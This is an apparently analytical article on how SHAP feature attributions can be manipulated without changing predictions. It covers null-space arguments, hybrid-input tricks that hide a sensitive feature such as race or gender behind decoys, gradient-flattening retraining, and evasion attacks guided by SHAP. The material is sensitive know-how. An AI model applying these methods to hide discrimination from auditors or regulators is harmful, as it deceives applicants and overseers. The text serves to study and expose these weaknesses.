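The model f = 3a + b + 2ab, with input (1,1) and baseline (0,0), has the coalition values 0, 3, 1 and 6. Its two features are the only members of the partial coalitions, so the difference formula has a single term, v(a) − v(b) = 3 − 1 = 2. This is the gap between the SHAP values of 4 and 2. Exchanging the 3 and the 1 reverses it:

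| Model | No feature | a | b | a and b | SHAP value of a | SHAP value of b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3a + b + 2ab | 0 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| a + 3b + 2ab | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 4 |

The two models give the same output on (0,0) and (1,1) and differ only on the hybrid inputs (1,0) and (0,1). If a and b are always equal in real records, no prediction on those records changes.

Suppose the output is a risk score and a lender refuses anyone who scores 5 or more. Both models give the applicant a score of 6, so the lender refuses either way. But the refusal letter gives a as the main reason under the first model and b under the second. If a is the applicant's neighbourhood and b is a missed payment, the second letter is much easier to defend.

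Efficiency keeps the total at 6 in both rows, so b can gain only what a loses. In general, if the prediction and the background data stay the same, an attacker can only move credit between features, so checking that the SHAP values add up correctly will not expose the change.

### What SHAP values leave out

Subtracting the average background prediction from every coalition value sets the value of the empty coalition to zero. A value function for d features then consists of 2^d − 1 numbers, one for each non-empty coalition, and SHAP reduces them to d numbers.

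*The Geometry of Cooperative Game Solutions* (2026) treats these value functions as a vector space of dimension 2^d − 1. One basis consists of the elementary games from the proof that the Shapley formula is unique. In the elementary game of a single feature, that feature has a SHAP value of 1 and every other feature has 0, so we can combine these games to produce any list of d SHAP values. By linear algebra, the changes to v that leave every SHAP value the same therefore form a space of dimension 2^d − 1 − d, called the null space. It has 1 dimension for two features, 4 for three, 1,013 for ten and 1,048,555 for twenty.

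For two features, the null space consists of the changes that raise or lower v(a) and v(b) by the same amount. Adding 1 to both in the worked example gives the coalition values 0, 4, 2 and 6, and the SHAP values are still 4 and 2. These are the coalition values of the model 4a + 2b, in which the features do not interact, so we cannot tell from the SHAP values alone whether a and b reinforce each other.

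A rank inversion changes the SHAP values, so it lies outside the null space. With ten features, fixing the prediction and the baseline still leaves 1,022 partial coalition values that can vary. Of these 1,022 dimensions, 1,013 don't affect the SHAP values, and the other 9 move credit between features. An attacker needs only the 9 to invert a ranking. But the other 1,013 also help, because a huge number of value functions produce any given set of SHAP values, and the attacker needs to reach only one of them. Those 1,013 dimensions also limit what an auditor can conclude from comparing SHAP values, because two models with identical values for a person may behave very differently on the hybrid inputs.

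#### A ranking that stays the same when it should change

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* that the null space can make a ranking misleading. They judge a ranking by its inclusion AUC, which they calculate by adding the players in ranked order and summing the values of the coalitions formed. Rankings that place the strongest positive players early tend to score higher.

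Suppose a model is 3a + 2b + c, the input is (1,1,1) and the baseline is (0,0,0). The SHAP values are 3, 2 and 1. Switching the features from baseline to input in that order gives outputs of 3, 5 and 6, which total 14, the highest of any order. Now suppose the model also adds 2 whenever exactly one of a and b is 1. This extra term is 0 at both the input and the baseline, so the prediction stays at 6. Because the term also treats a and b alike, the SHAP values stay the same. But the order a, b, c now totals 5 + 5 + 6 = 16, while a, c, b totals 5 + 6 + 6 = 17, so the SHAP ranking no longer gives the best order.

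The extra term belongs to a basis of the null space that Li and colleagues take from Yokote, Funaki and Kamijo. For every group of at least two players, the basis contains a game whose value is 1 when exactly one member of the group is present and 0 otherwise. Li and colleagues use these games to prove that, for three or more players, the possible orders can always be divided into at least two sets such that, for any value function, some change in the null space moves all the best orders into any chosen set. The change leaves the SHAP values the same. Li and colleagues say that Bilodeau and others use the same null space to prove that SHAP cannot distinguish functions with different local behaviour.

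In the theorem, the ranking stays fixed while the best order changes, which is the opposite of rank inversion. The theorem also allows the change to v to be as large as necessary, and it does not show whether a trained model would ever have such a value function. A reader who wants to know what drove a decision may not care about the inclusion AUC.

Li and colleagues blame the linearity of the Shapley formula and propose nonlinear alternatives. They tested these alternatives on boosted trees trained on 12 datasets. On ten of the datasets, the best of six nonlinear methods had a higher average inclusion AUC than the best of 11 linear ones, though the margin was below 2% on six of those ten. They did not test whether the nonlinear values are harder to manipulate. The nonlinear methods still condense 2^d coalition values into d scores, so some changes in the coalition values leave the scores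 unchanged.

### What no input or background can do

Under interventional SHAP, a feature that the model ignores everywhere receives an attribution of exactly zero for every input and every set of background data. Because of this null-player property, an attacker who controls only the input and background data cannot raise the feature's attribution and would have to change the model.

Adding or removing such a feature does not change the other features' Shapley values either. *Tractability Frontiers of the Shapley Value for Aggregate Conjunctive Queries* (2025) lists this as a basic fact about null players, and Wang and Jia prove it by adding a player who contributes nothing and showing that every other player's value stays the same. A lender therefore cannot dilute a sensitive feature's credit by adding columns that the model ignores, except under conditional SHAP, where adding a copied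 column can dilute it.

The guarantee does not cover features that influence the model but cause nothing in the world, or features that matter only on hybrid inputs. A model's owner can deliberately make a feature matter only on hybrid inputs.

Trained models also rarely ignore a feature completely, and the guarantee no longer applies if the model gives even a small weight to a column of pure noise. But in a linear model, a feature with a coefficient of 0.01 would have to be 50 units from the background mean to reach a SHAP value of 0.5. An outsider who can enter only plausible values will not get such a feature to the top of the ranking unless the leading features also have small SHAP values for that person. Nonlinear models have no such simple bound, because their output can be flat in one region and steep in another.

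### The contrast with evasion attacks

Most research on attacks against machine learning concerns the prediction. In an evasion attack, someone slightly changes an input so that a trained model gets it wrong. Sharma, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of IoT Intrusion Detection via SHAP-Based Attribution Fingerprinting*, state the usual white-box version for a system that detects attacks on networks of connected devices. The attacker knows the classifier f and its parameters and looks for a change δ such that

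$$f(x+\delta)\neq f(x),\qquad \lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon$$

The limit ε keeps the altered input close to the original. An evasion attack tries to change the prediction, but an attack on the ranking has to leave it unchanged.

| | Evasion attack | Rank inversion |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A different prediction | A different order of features |
| Constraint | The input changes only slightly | Predictions stay the same, or nearly so |
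| What the attacker alters | The input | The model, the input or the background data |
| Victim | Whoever acts on the prediction | Whoever relies on the explanation |
| Visible symptom | Wrong decisions and falling accuracy | None in the predictions |

*Fooling SHAP with Output Shuffling Attacks* (Yuan and Dasgupta, 2024) describes attacks that fit neither column because they need no white-box access and change some individual predictions.

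In the lending example, an applicant who lowers their score from 6 to 4 by misstating their income carries out an evasion attack, and the lender loses money if the loan goes bad. The lender inverts a ranking if its letter names the missed payment instead of the neighbourhood. The decision stays the same, but the applicant may try to fix the wrong problem, and a regulator may overlook discrimination.

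Evasion attacks eventually leave evidence outside the model. Borrowers default, or an intruder is found in a network that the detector classified as safe, and the operator can compare these outcomes with the predictions. But nobody later observes the "true" SHAP ranking of a loan application, and a bank that monitors accuracy, default rates and the distribution of scores will see nothing unusual after an inversion.

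The usual defences also assume that the model's owner is honest and wants to keep outsiders from fooling the model. That assumption suits evasion, where the owner is normally the victim. In a rank inversion, the owner may be the attacker, and in that case asking them to harden or monitor the model would not help.

### When attacks on the prediction also change the ranking

An evasion attack that changes the output SHAP explains also changes the SHAP values. If an attack lowers the predicted probability from 0.9 to 0.2 and the background stays the same, then by the efficiency property the sum of the SHAP values must fall by 0.7. The feature ranking can stay the same, but in practice it often changes.

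In *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning*, Baviskar (2025) measured how much such attacks damage a credit-scoring model, a small neural network trained on loan-default data. The simulated attacker had white-box access and could change an applicant's features only slightly. Baviskar used two standard methods. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step in the direction that increases the model's error, and projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps within the same limit.

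Under PGD, accuracy fell from 81.3% to 74.3%. The AUROC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk score than a randomly chosen non-defaulter, fell from 0.7350 to 0.6575. The estimated loss on the loan portfolio rose by about 5%. FGSM did nearly as much damage, lowering accuracy to 75.6% and the AUROC to 0.6584.

Baviskar also compared each applicant's SHAP values before and after the attack and reports that both the values and the ranking changed, with the values shifting more under PGD. The explanations often changed before the AUROC fell noticeably, so Baviskar suggests using such changes as an early warning. It is mathematically possible for the explanations to change first, because a ranking can change while the prediction stays the same. But the preprint gives no figures for the SHAP shift, so readers cannot tell how large it was or how often it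 preceded the drop in AUROC.

Sharma and colleagues trained a neural network to recognise malicious traffic from 39 features, attacked it with FGSM and PGD, and compared the global SHAP rankings before and after. Under FGSM, the time between packets rose from 33rd place to 2nd, the total packet size rose from 20th to 3rd, and the number of acknowledgement flags fell from 2nd to 11th. Under PGD, these features moved to 4th, 9th and 6th respectively. The feature "Number" stayed in first place under both attacks.

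Sharma and colleagues also list results for DeepFool, a method that searches for the smallest change that flips a decision. Its SHAP values match those for FGSM to the last digit in every row. Two different attacks are very unlikely to produce identical values by chance, so the DeepFool column probably contains a copying error and should not count as separate evidence.

These rankings show that small changes to the inputs can drastically rearrange SHAP values, even in a global average. They do not show rank inversion with a fixed prediction, because the attacks were designed to change the prediction. Some of the movement may have occurred because the network classified the traffic differently after the attack. Separating the two effects would require looking only at inputs whose predictions stayed the same.

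### Attacks that use SHAP as a guide

An attacker can also use a correct SHAP explanation to attack the prediction. The explanation shows which parts of the input support the current decision, and so which parts are worth changing. Mollard, Becker and Röhrbein (2026), in *Adversarial Evasion Attacks on Computer Vision using SHAP Values*, built a white-box attack on image classifiers from this idea and compared it with an iterative version of FGSM. The table shows how often each attack caused a misclassification:

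| Images | Accuracy without attack | FGSM | SHAP-guided attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal faces | 99.5% | 52% | 73% |
| Cats and dogs | 98% | 98% | 89% |
| Handwritten digits | 99% | 34% | 60% |
| Faces of women and men | 97% | 69% | 98% |

The SHAP-guided attack did better than FGSM on three of the four datasets. Mollard and colleagues suggest that this is because gradients can become uninformative. When a classifier fits the data almost perfectly, its error is close to zero, and so is the gradient of the error. In some cases, FGSM made the classifier more confident in the correct answer. SHAP values depend only on how the output responds to the pixels, not on the error.

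The percentages for the two attacks are only roughly comparable, because Mollard and colleagues set the strength of each attack separately and judged by eye whether the changes were equally hard to see. On the handwritten digits, the changes were slightly visible with both attacks. Part of the gap could come from one attack altering the images slightly more than the other. The study also compares the SHAP-guided attack with only one other attack, so it does not establish that SHAP is a better guide than gradients in general.

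In this kind of attack, the attacker leaves the explanation unaltered and benefits from accurate SHAP values. A rank inversion instead relies on a reader believing a misleading order. A company that publishes detailed explanations to be transparent may therefore make evasion easier. If it manipulates those explanations, it deceives the people they were meant to help.

### Detectors that rely on SHAP

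Evasion attacks disturb SHAP values, so defenders can look for the disturbance. Sharma and colleagues calculated SHAP values for unaltered traffic and trained an autoencoder on them. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input, then tries to reconstruct it. It reconstructs patterns less accurately when they differ from its training data, so a large error suggests that someone has tampered with the traffic.

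In a test on 10,000 unaltered samples and 10,000 attacked samples for each attack method, the detector raised 45 false alarms, compared with 265 for a similar autoencoder trained with examples of FGSM attacks. The detector missed 52 FGSM, 0 PGD and 96 DeepFool attacks, while the other autoencoder missed 1,023, 790 and 3,351, respectively.

These results are impressive, but the test may have been easier than real use. Sharma and colleagues built their SHAP patterns from malicious traffic only, so the detector learned the patterns of malicious traffic that the classifier labels correctly. A successful evasion attack makes the classifier label the traffic harmless, and by the efficiency property this alone changes the sum of the SHAP values. Harmless traffic that the classifier labels correctly also has a different sum, and the reported results do not show how often the detector would mistake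 it for an attack.

All three attacks were also standard methods that target only the prediction. An attacker with white-box access to the detector could try to find an input that changes the prediction and also has ordinary-looking SHAP values. Efficiency prevents the SHAP values from staying exactly the same, but they could still resemble those of genuine harmless traffic. The detector's results on known attacks do not guarantee that it would catch such an input.

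The detector also depends on SHAP values that have not been tampered with. If someone alters the model or the background data to change those values, the autoencoder receives unreliable input and its alarms no longer have a clear meaning. An attacker who inverts rankings could therefore disable a defence against evasion without changing any predictions.

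## How can a changed model make SHAP credit a feature that its real decisions ignore?

Interventional SHAP evaluates a model largely on hybrid inputs, many of which never occur in use. Whoever controls the model can change its outputs on those that never occur without changing any real decision, and SHAP averages these outputs into the ranking. If the explainer relies on gradients, the owner of a neural network can also make the model flat around real records, so that a feature appears to have no effect there even though it may still decide the output.

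### Three features and four real records

Suppose a lender's records contain three binary features. The first, s, is a sensitive characteristic such as sex. The second, u, is innocuous. The third, t, is 1 when exactly one of s and u is 1 (t = s XOR u), so only four of the eight possible combinations occur in real data. The lender's original model outputs s for every input. An altered model outputs s for the four combinations that occur and u for the four that cannot.

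| Input (s, u, t) | Occurs in real data | Original model | Altered model |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0,0) | yes | 0 | 0 |
| (0,1,1) | yes | 0 | 0 |
| (1,0,1) | yes | 1 | 1 |
| (1,1,0) | yes | 1 | 1 |
| (0,0,1) | no | 0 | 0 |
| (0,1,0) | no | 0 | 1 |
| (1,0,0) | no | 1 | 0 |
| (1,1,1) | no | 1 | 1 |

Every real applicant gets the same result from both models. The models differ only on (0,1,0) and (1,0,0), because s and u are equal in the other two impossible records.

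Let the input to explain be (1,1,0), with the four real records as background data. If only s is known, the hybrid inputs are (1,0,0), (1,1,1), (1,0,1) and (1,1,0). The original model outputs 1 for all four. The altered model outputs 0 for the first and 1 for the rest, so v(s) falls from 1 to 3/4. The other coalition values follow in the same way:

| Known features | v(S), original model | v(S), altered model |
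|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| s | 1 | 3/4 |
| u | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| t | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| s and u | 1 | 1 |
| s and t | 1 | 1/2 |
| u and t | 1/2 | 1 |
| all three | 1 | 1 |

The SHAP values of s, u and t are 1/2, 0 and 0 for the original model, and 1/8, 3/8 and 0 for the altered model. Both sets add up to 1/2, as efficiency requires. The SHAP value of s minus that of u is, by the difference formula, 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2 for the original model and 0 − 1/4 = −1/4 for the altered one, so u ranks first in the altered model.

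The sensitive feature keeps 1/8 because half of the hybrid inputs for the partial coalitions match real records, and there the altered model must still output s. Using the single baseline (0,0,0) removes this remainder, because the only hybrid inputs on which s and u then differ are (1,0,0) and (0,1,0), and both are impossible. The SHAP values change from 1, 0, 0 to 0, 1, 0, a complete inversion.

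The trick works better for some applicants than for others. For the applicant (1,0,1), with the four real records as background, the altered model's SHAP values are 3/8 for s, −1/8 for u and 1/4 for t. Because u is 0 but the prediction is 1, u cannot account for the high score, and s stays first. Over all four real records, s and u tie in the global ranking with a mean absolute SHAP value of 1/4 each, compared with 1/2 for s and 0 for u under the original model.

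#### Is the altered ranking wrong?

The ranking correctly describes the altered model, which must respond to u on some inputs, because otherwise the null-player property would make u's SHAP value zero. Reading the ranking as an account of real decisions is a mistake, because u never changes those decisions once s is known. Kumar and colleagues call the use of hybrid inputs inherently misleading, which is fair if the reader wants to know why a bank refused a loan, but not if the reader is testing the program itself.

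When some columns determine others, a model's decisions on real records don't show which columns it reads. In the example, s also equals u XOR t on the four real records, so a third model could output u XOR t and make the same four decisions without reading s. Interventional SHAP would then correctly give s zero credit, although the lender would still be separating applicants perfectly by sex.

### From the example to court and credit data

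Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, tested this principle on trained models and public data. Their altered model uses a classifier that tries to tell real records from artificial ones, then applies a biased rule to inputs that look real and a harmless rule to the others. The construction does not need the model's gradients but, as Yuan and Dasgupta note, it does need access to the underlying dataset, which a model's owner normally has and an outsider may not.

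The biased rules were as discriminatory as possible, because each used only one sensitive feature. The harmless rules used one or two decoys, meaning features that the attacker wants to see at the top of the ranking instead. For the court and crime data, the decoys were artificial columns uncorrelated with the sensitive feature. For the credit data, the decoy was a real column, the loan rate as a percentage of income. Slack and colleagues then ran KernelSHAP on held-out records and counted how often the sensitive feature lost first place:

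| Dataset | Records | Sensitive feature | Lost first place, one decoy | Lost first place, two decoys | Agreement with the biased rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (risk of reoffending, Florida) | 6,172 defendants | Race | 84% | 67% | 91% |
| Communities and Crime (United States) | 1,994 communities | White share of population | 100% | 71% | 75% |
| German Credit | 1,000 applicants | Gender | 85% | not tested | 80% |

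The biased rules used only the sensitive feature, so a faithful ranking would have put it first. With one decoy, KernelSHAP failed to put it first for at least five in six held-out records on every dataset.

Slack and colleagues ran the same test on LIME, an explanation method that fits a simple model to the outputs for randomly altered copies of the input. LIME was easier to fool. When the attack used one decoy, LIME ranked it first for every held-out record in the court and crime data and for 91% in the credit data. In one COMPAS case, race had a LIME coefficient of −0.42 before the change and 0.0 after it. In the corresponding SHAP explanation, race lost most of its credit but not all.

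#### Why race keeps some credit

Slack and colleagues attribute the difference to efficiency. LIME has no such rule, so it can leave a real prediction partly unexplained.

In an idealised case, an altered model has ten features and an average prediction of 0.5 on the background records, and the decoy is 1 in half of those records. The model outputs the sensitive feature on real records and the decoy on every hybrid input, even one with a single replaced value. For a person whose sensitive feature and decoy are both 1, SHAP credits the decoy with the whole 0.5 difference between the model's prediction and the background average. The other nine features, including the sensitive one, get no credit.

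For a person whose sensitive feature is 1 but whose decoy is 0, the expected output drops from 0.5 to 0 once the decoy is known, but the prediction for the complete, real record is 1. The value function therefore combines a −0.5 effect from the decoy with a jump of 1 that appears only when all ten features are known. SHAP divides that jump equally, so each feature gets 0.1. The decoy ends with −0.4 and the other nine features with 0.1 each, which adds up to the required 0.5.

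The decoy still ranks first by absolute value for this person, even though its negative SHAP value means it counted against the prediction. The sensitive feature gets 0.1, the same as eight features that don't affect the decision.

Two decoys make the margin much smaller. In the experiments, the harmless rule for two decoys output 1 when exactly one of them was 1. Neither decoy is informative without the other, so SHAP splits their effect. In the ten-feature case, a person whose decoys contradict the prediction would get −0.15 for each decoy and 0.1 for every other feature, including the sensitive one. Each decoy's lead in absolute value would then be 0.05 instead of 0.3, and a few hybrid inputs on which the model still uses race would be enough to make race rank first again. This is consistent with the lower success rates of 67% and 71%.

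#### The real predictions changed too

In the three-feature example, the altered model agrees with the original on every real record. The experimental models built to fool SHAP agreed with the biased rule less often, on 91% of the held-out records in COMPAS, 80% in German Credit and only 75% in Communities and Crime. Against LIME, the agreement was 100% on all three datasets.

The classifier sometimes labels a real record as artificial, and the harmless rule is then applied to a real case. If the harmless rule is effectively random, it matches the biased rule half the time by chance, so a disagreement of 25% would mean that the classifier mislabeled about half of the real communities. An operator who compared the old and new predictions would notice that a quarter of them had flipped. For Communities and Crime, the result shows that a ranking can hide a strong bias, but not that it can do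 so while the predictions stay the same.

SHAP is harder to fool here than LIME because its hybrid inputs look more like real records. LIME adds noise to every value, but a SHAP hybrid with only one replaced value may look ordinary.

### When hybrids look real

The effect disappears if the model cannot distinguish hybrid inputs from real records. Slack and colleagues showed this on COMPAS with many classifiers of varying quality, measured by F1 score. The score runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a classifier flags most of the artificial records and few real ones. With the poorest classifiers, both explanation methods correctly ranked race as the most important feature.

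SHAP began to fail when the classifiers' F1 score reached about 0.45, but the failure grew gradually as they improved, and only a very accurate classifier hid race completely. LIME failed abruptly once the score passed about 0.8. There is no single threshold below which a SHAP ranking is safe, because even a mediocre classifier misleads SHAP for some people.

The three-feature example is one extreme, because t shows with certainty whether a record is possible. At the other extreme, all features are independent and every combination of values occurs in practice, so any change to the model's outputs for hybrid inputs also changes its outputs for some real people. Most datasets fall between the two. Unrealistic hybrids are easier to recognise when columns are strongly related, such as age and years of employment.

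The attack's success also depends on the explainer and its settings. A model built to deceive LIME had no effect on SHAP, and models built to deceive SHAP had mixed success against LIME. Slack and colleagues summarised the background data as ten typical records when they built the attack on SHAP. The attack worked equally well when the explainer used five or fifteen records, and better when every background value was zero. In the three-feature example, the all-zero baseline likewise turns a partial inversion into a complete one.

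#### Later repetitions

Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025), in *SHLIME*, repeated the COMPAS experiment with nearly identical results. The attack again fooled SHAP gradually, starting at an F1 score of about 0.5, and LIME sharply, at about 0.75. They mostly used the original code on the same data, so their work confirms that the published results are reproducible but adds little evidence that the effect would appear on other data or with independently written code.

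The original study leaves more doubt about how closely an altered model can match the biased rule, and a second repetition gives better figures. Carmichael and Scheirer (2022), in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, used the same three datasets. The table shows their results for SHAP:

| Dataset | Agreement with the biased rule | Accuracy in telling real from artificial records |
|---|---|---|
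| COMPAS | 93% with one decoy, 91% with two | 82% |
| German Credit | 83% | 71% |
| Communities and Crime | 97% with one decoy, 99% with two | 85% |

Accuracy here is the average of the success rates on real and artificial records, so guessing would score 50%. Accuracy for LIME was 99% on all three datasets, which supports the view that SHAP's hybrid inputs are harder to recognise.

On Communities and Crime, agreement was far higher than the 75% in the original study, so 75% was not a fixed limit of the method. On German Credit, about one prediction in six still changed.

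Carmichael and Scheirer also measured how well each ranking matched the features that the model really used, using a rank correlation where 1 is a perfect match. With the attack, SHAP's score fell from 0.29 to 0.24 on COMPAS, from 0.24 to 0.12 on German Credit, and from 0.08 to 0.07 on Communities and Crime. They call the attack quite effective, but two of these three drops are small. Part of the reason is that the measure compares the order of all features, so when a model uses only one, the arbitrary order of the rest dominates the result. Scores were low even without the attack. The share of people for whom race loses first place is much easier to interpret.

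### Columns that repeat each other

Impossible hybrids arise most easily when one column is a fixed function of others. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev and colleagues, 2020) gives a credit example that needs only simple algebra. A bank scores applicants by 0.9 times gender plus 0.1 times income, with men coded as 1, women as −1, and income rescaled to a similar size. This model discriminates heavily by gender. The bank then adds a column for taxes, which are always 40% of income.

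The expression 0.4 × income − taxes is therefore zero for every real applicant, so the bank can add any multiple of it to the score without changing a decision. Adding ten times the expression raises income's weight from 0.1 to 4.1 and gives taxes a weight of −10.

Anders and colleagues did not test SHAP on this example, but SHAP values are easy to calculate for a linear score, since each is the feature's weight times its distance from the background mean. Take a woman whose income is one unit above average, and suppose that the background contains equal numbers of men and women:

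| Feature | SHAP value, original score | SHAP value, altered score |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| Income | 0.1 | 4.1 |
| Taxes | 0 | −4 |

Both columns of the table add up to −0.8, and the bank treats the woman as before, but gender has dropped from first place to last. SHAP gets the large values for income and taxes by combining her income with other people's taxes, and her taxes with other people's incomes. These hybrid inputs describe people who cannot exist under a fixed tax rate.

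Gender keeps all its credit here, but the bank has inflated the two financial features with contributions that almost cancel. A reader who sees all the numbers may wonder why income and taxes have such large, opposite contributions, but the ranking alone doesn't show this. Anders and colleagues used a simpler explanation method, the gradient multiplied by the input, which also highlighted the financial features instead of gender.

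#### Slopes that the data do not fix

The credit example rests on a theorem about gradients. Suppose real data have D features but lie on a smooth surface with only d dimensions. In the bank's data, D is 3 and d is 2, because the tax column adds no new direction in which applicants can differ. The model's outputs for real data determine its slope along the surface, but not in the remaining D − d directions, which lead away from real data.

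Anders and colleagues prove that for any such model and any chosen target explanation, another model exists that gives the same outputs on all real data and has a gradient explanation close to the target. The mean squared error between the explanation and the target is at most d/D, where D is the number of features, d is the number of directions in which the real data vary, and the largest possible error for one feature is 1. If 1,000 features vary in only 10 directions, the bound is 0.01. For the bank, the bound is 2/3, which guarantees very little, so the theorem matters mostly for images and other data with many redundant features.

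The theorem shows only what is possible, and it assumes that the data lie exactly on the surface. In practice, Anders and colleagues retrained image classifiers until their explanations showed the number 42, whatever was in the picture. The classifiers' accuracy changed by about 0.2%. A single altered model produced false explanations under several gradient-based methods at once, including Integrated Gradients, which works like GradientSHAP but with a single baseline. This is the closest the study comes to testing SHAP.

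### How a steep step hides from gradients

A gradient measures how the output responds to a tiny change in a feature. It can be zero even where a larger change would reverse the decision. Suppose a model contains the rule "output 1 if s is at least 0.5, otherwise 0", and s is always 0 or 1 in real records. Changing s from 0 to 1 changes the output from 0 to 1, but the gradient is zero at both values, and everywhere else except at 0.5.

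Suppose the whole model is this rule plus 0.2 times a harmless feature u, with baseline (0,0) and input (1,1). The model outputs 0 with neither feature present, 1 with s alone, 0.2 with u alone and 1.2 with both, so the exact SHAP values are 1 for s and 0.2 for u. GradientSHAP samples the slope at random points on the line between the baseline and the input. The slope in s is zero everywhere except at s = 0.5, which a random draw will almost never hit. GradientSHAP therefore reports 0 for s and 0.2 for u, ranking s last even though it accounts for most of the change in output.

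These numbers sum to 0.2 instead of 1.2, so GradientSHAP has also lost its efficiency property, which holds only if the model's output changes smoothly enough. A neural network usually has a very steep slope instead of a perfect step. Suppose the output rises from 0 to 1 as s goes from 0.495 to 0.505, a slope of 100. A random point has a 1% chance of falling on this stretch, so the average over infinitely many points is 100 × 0.01 = 1, the correct value. But software samples a limited number of points, and with 100 of them, the chance that all miss the slope and s gets no credit is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%.

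KernelSHAP does not have this problem, because it changes s from 0 to 1 in one go and records the full difference in output. TreeSHAP does not have it either, since it uses no gradients. Two programs that both report "SHAP values" can therefore produce opposite rankings on a model with steep steps. An owner who knows that an auditor will use gradients can exploit this, but the step would not fool an auditor who uses coalitions. To fool that auditor, the owner would have to change the model's outputs on hybrid inputs.

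### Networks retrained to look insensitive

In *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation* (2019), Heo, Joo and Moon were the first to change explanations by retraining a model instead of altering its inputs. They tested three large image classifiers with methods that highlight the important parts of a picture, but did not test SHAP. In one test, they trained the networks to highlight the frame of the picture instead of the object. In another, they swapped the explanations for elephants and fire engines. The swap worked on about 95% of test images with one network and one method, but failed almost completely with another network. Accuracy fell by about two percentage points, or about one point if a prediction counts as correct when the right label is among the top five.

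Retraining might change how a network reaches decisions, in which case its new explanation could be accurate. Heo and colleagues tested this by disturbing each image's pixels in order of importance and measuring how quickly the prediction deteriorated. Disturbing pixels in the original order damaged the predictions of the original and retrained networks equally, which suggests that both relied on much the same parts of the image. Using the new, false ranking did less damage than disturbing pixels in a random order.

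They also found it much harder to fool a method that averages gradients over many noisy copies of the input. Producing convincing false explanations lowered the model's top-five accuracy by about 10 percentage points. GradientSHAP also averages over many points, so it might be similarly hard to fool.

#### Results for SHAP

In *You Shouldn’t Trust Me*, Dimanov, Bhatt and colleagues (2020) applied a similar idea to tables of personal data. They further trained existing neural networks with a penalty on the gradient for one chosen feature, such as gender or race, aiming to keep predictions similar while making the slope in that feature almost zero at the training records. They then compared explanations from six methods before and after this extra training. The method they label SHAP is expected gradients, the calculation behind GradientSHAP.

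The table shows the results for gender in the Adult dataset, which the study takes from a public collection of test data. The ranks count the top place as 0. All figures are averages over ten networks and refer to the training data:

| Explanation method | Average rank of gender, before → after | Records with gender in the top five, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP (expected gradients) | 4.5 → 12.0 | 3,821 → 0.1 |
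| Integrated Gradients | 3.9 → 11.4 | 4,511 → 5.3 |
| Plain gradients | 6.6 → 12.6 | 1,985 → 0.1 |
| LIME | 4.4 → 10.6 | 4,029 → 28.6 |

SHAP ranked gender first for an average of 106 records before the retraining and for none after it. Gender's most common position moved from near the top to last or almost last. Dimanov and colleagues also report the shift on held-out test data. Averaging over many points did not protect SHAP here, which suggests that the resistance Heo and colleagues saw in image classifiers does not carry over to small networks trained on tabular data.

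Retraining lowered test accuracy by 2.2 to 5.8 percentage points across ten combinations of dataset and sensitive feature, and it changed between 7% and 19% of the test predictions. So this method has not been shown to invert a ranking while keeping predictions fixed. The company's own staff could see the difference between the original and retrained networks, but a regulator who receives only the retrained one would have nothing to compare it with.

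#### Did the networks still use gender?

Gender's rank may have fallen for either of two reasons. The network's output may have become flat at the real records and steep between them, like the step in the example, so that the network still treats men and women differently. Or the penalty may have reduced the network's use of gender, in which case the lower rank is at least partly correct.

Dimanov and colleagues favour the first reading. They trained other networks on data in which everyone had the same value for the sensitive feature, and these were less accurate than the retrained networks. If the retrained networks had merely ignored the feature, both sets of networks should have been about equally accurate. The researchers also plotted how the average output changes when everyone's sensitive feature is set to a given value. Retraining could change this effect considerably, so the networks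 had not just kept their old behaviour with flatter slopes.

The LIME result points the other way. LIME doesn't use gradients but compares the model's outputs for altered copies of a record, so it should detect a large difference between men and women if the alterations are big enough to cross the step. Yet gender fell almost as far under LIME as under SHAP. KernelSHAP would have been a clearer test, because it swaps actual gender values and records the full effect, but it was not among the six methods. The experiment therefore shows that retraining can push a feature down a gradient-based SHAP ranking, but it is uncertain how much of that movement is false.

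Whichever reading is right, lowering the sensitive feature's rank did not reliably make the models fairer. Dimanov and colleagues compared groups, such as men and women, by how often they received favourable predictions, how often deserving people in each group received them, and how accurate the predictions were. After retraining, some models treated the groups more equally and others less equally, with no consistent pattern, possibly because other columns can reveal the sensitive feature. For example, a marital status of "husband" or "wife" reveals a person's gender.

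They illustrate the point with a model that ignores gender and scores five people by another feature. Both men who deserve a favourable outcome get one, but the only woman, who also deserves one, does not. Gender's SHAP value is correctly zero, even though the model's outcomes for deserving people differ by gender.

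## How can a small change to one input reorder its SHAP values?

An outsider who controls only their own input can sometimes reorder its SHAP values by changing it slightly, without altering the prediction. Mia and Pritom (2025) give a motive from computer security in *Explainable but Vulnerable*. An analyst who reads a misleading explanation may dismiss a correct alarm and let a malicious website through.

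Suppose feature i outranks feature j for the input x. The attacker looks for a change δ such that

$$|\phi_j(x+\delta)|>|\phi_i(x+\delta)|,\qquad |f(x+\delta)-f(x)|\le\tau,\qquad \lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon$$

The first condition inverts the ranking. The limit τ keeps the prediction nearly the same, whereas an evasion attack is meant to change it. The limit ε keeps the altered input close to the original. Instead of using τ, some studies require only that the predicted class stay the same. This gives the attacker more options, because the model's confidence can shift, and with it the sum of the SHAP values.

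### An inversion with two features

Let the model be f(a,b) = a + b + 0.2 sin(50(a − b)), with baseline (0,0). It adds its two inputs and a small, rapidly oscillating term. The original input has a = b = 0.33π, or about 1.037. The attacker raises a and lowers b by π/50, about 0.063, or 6% of each value.

| | Original input | Altered input |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1.037 | 1.100 |
| b | 1.037 | 0.974 |
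| v(a), with b at 0 | 1.237 | 0.900 |
| v(b), with a at 0 | 0.837 | 1.174 |
| Prediction | 2.073 | 2.073 |
| SHAP value of a | 1.237 | 0.900 |
| SHAP value of b | 0.837 | 1.174 |

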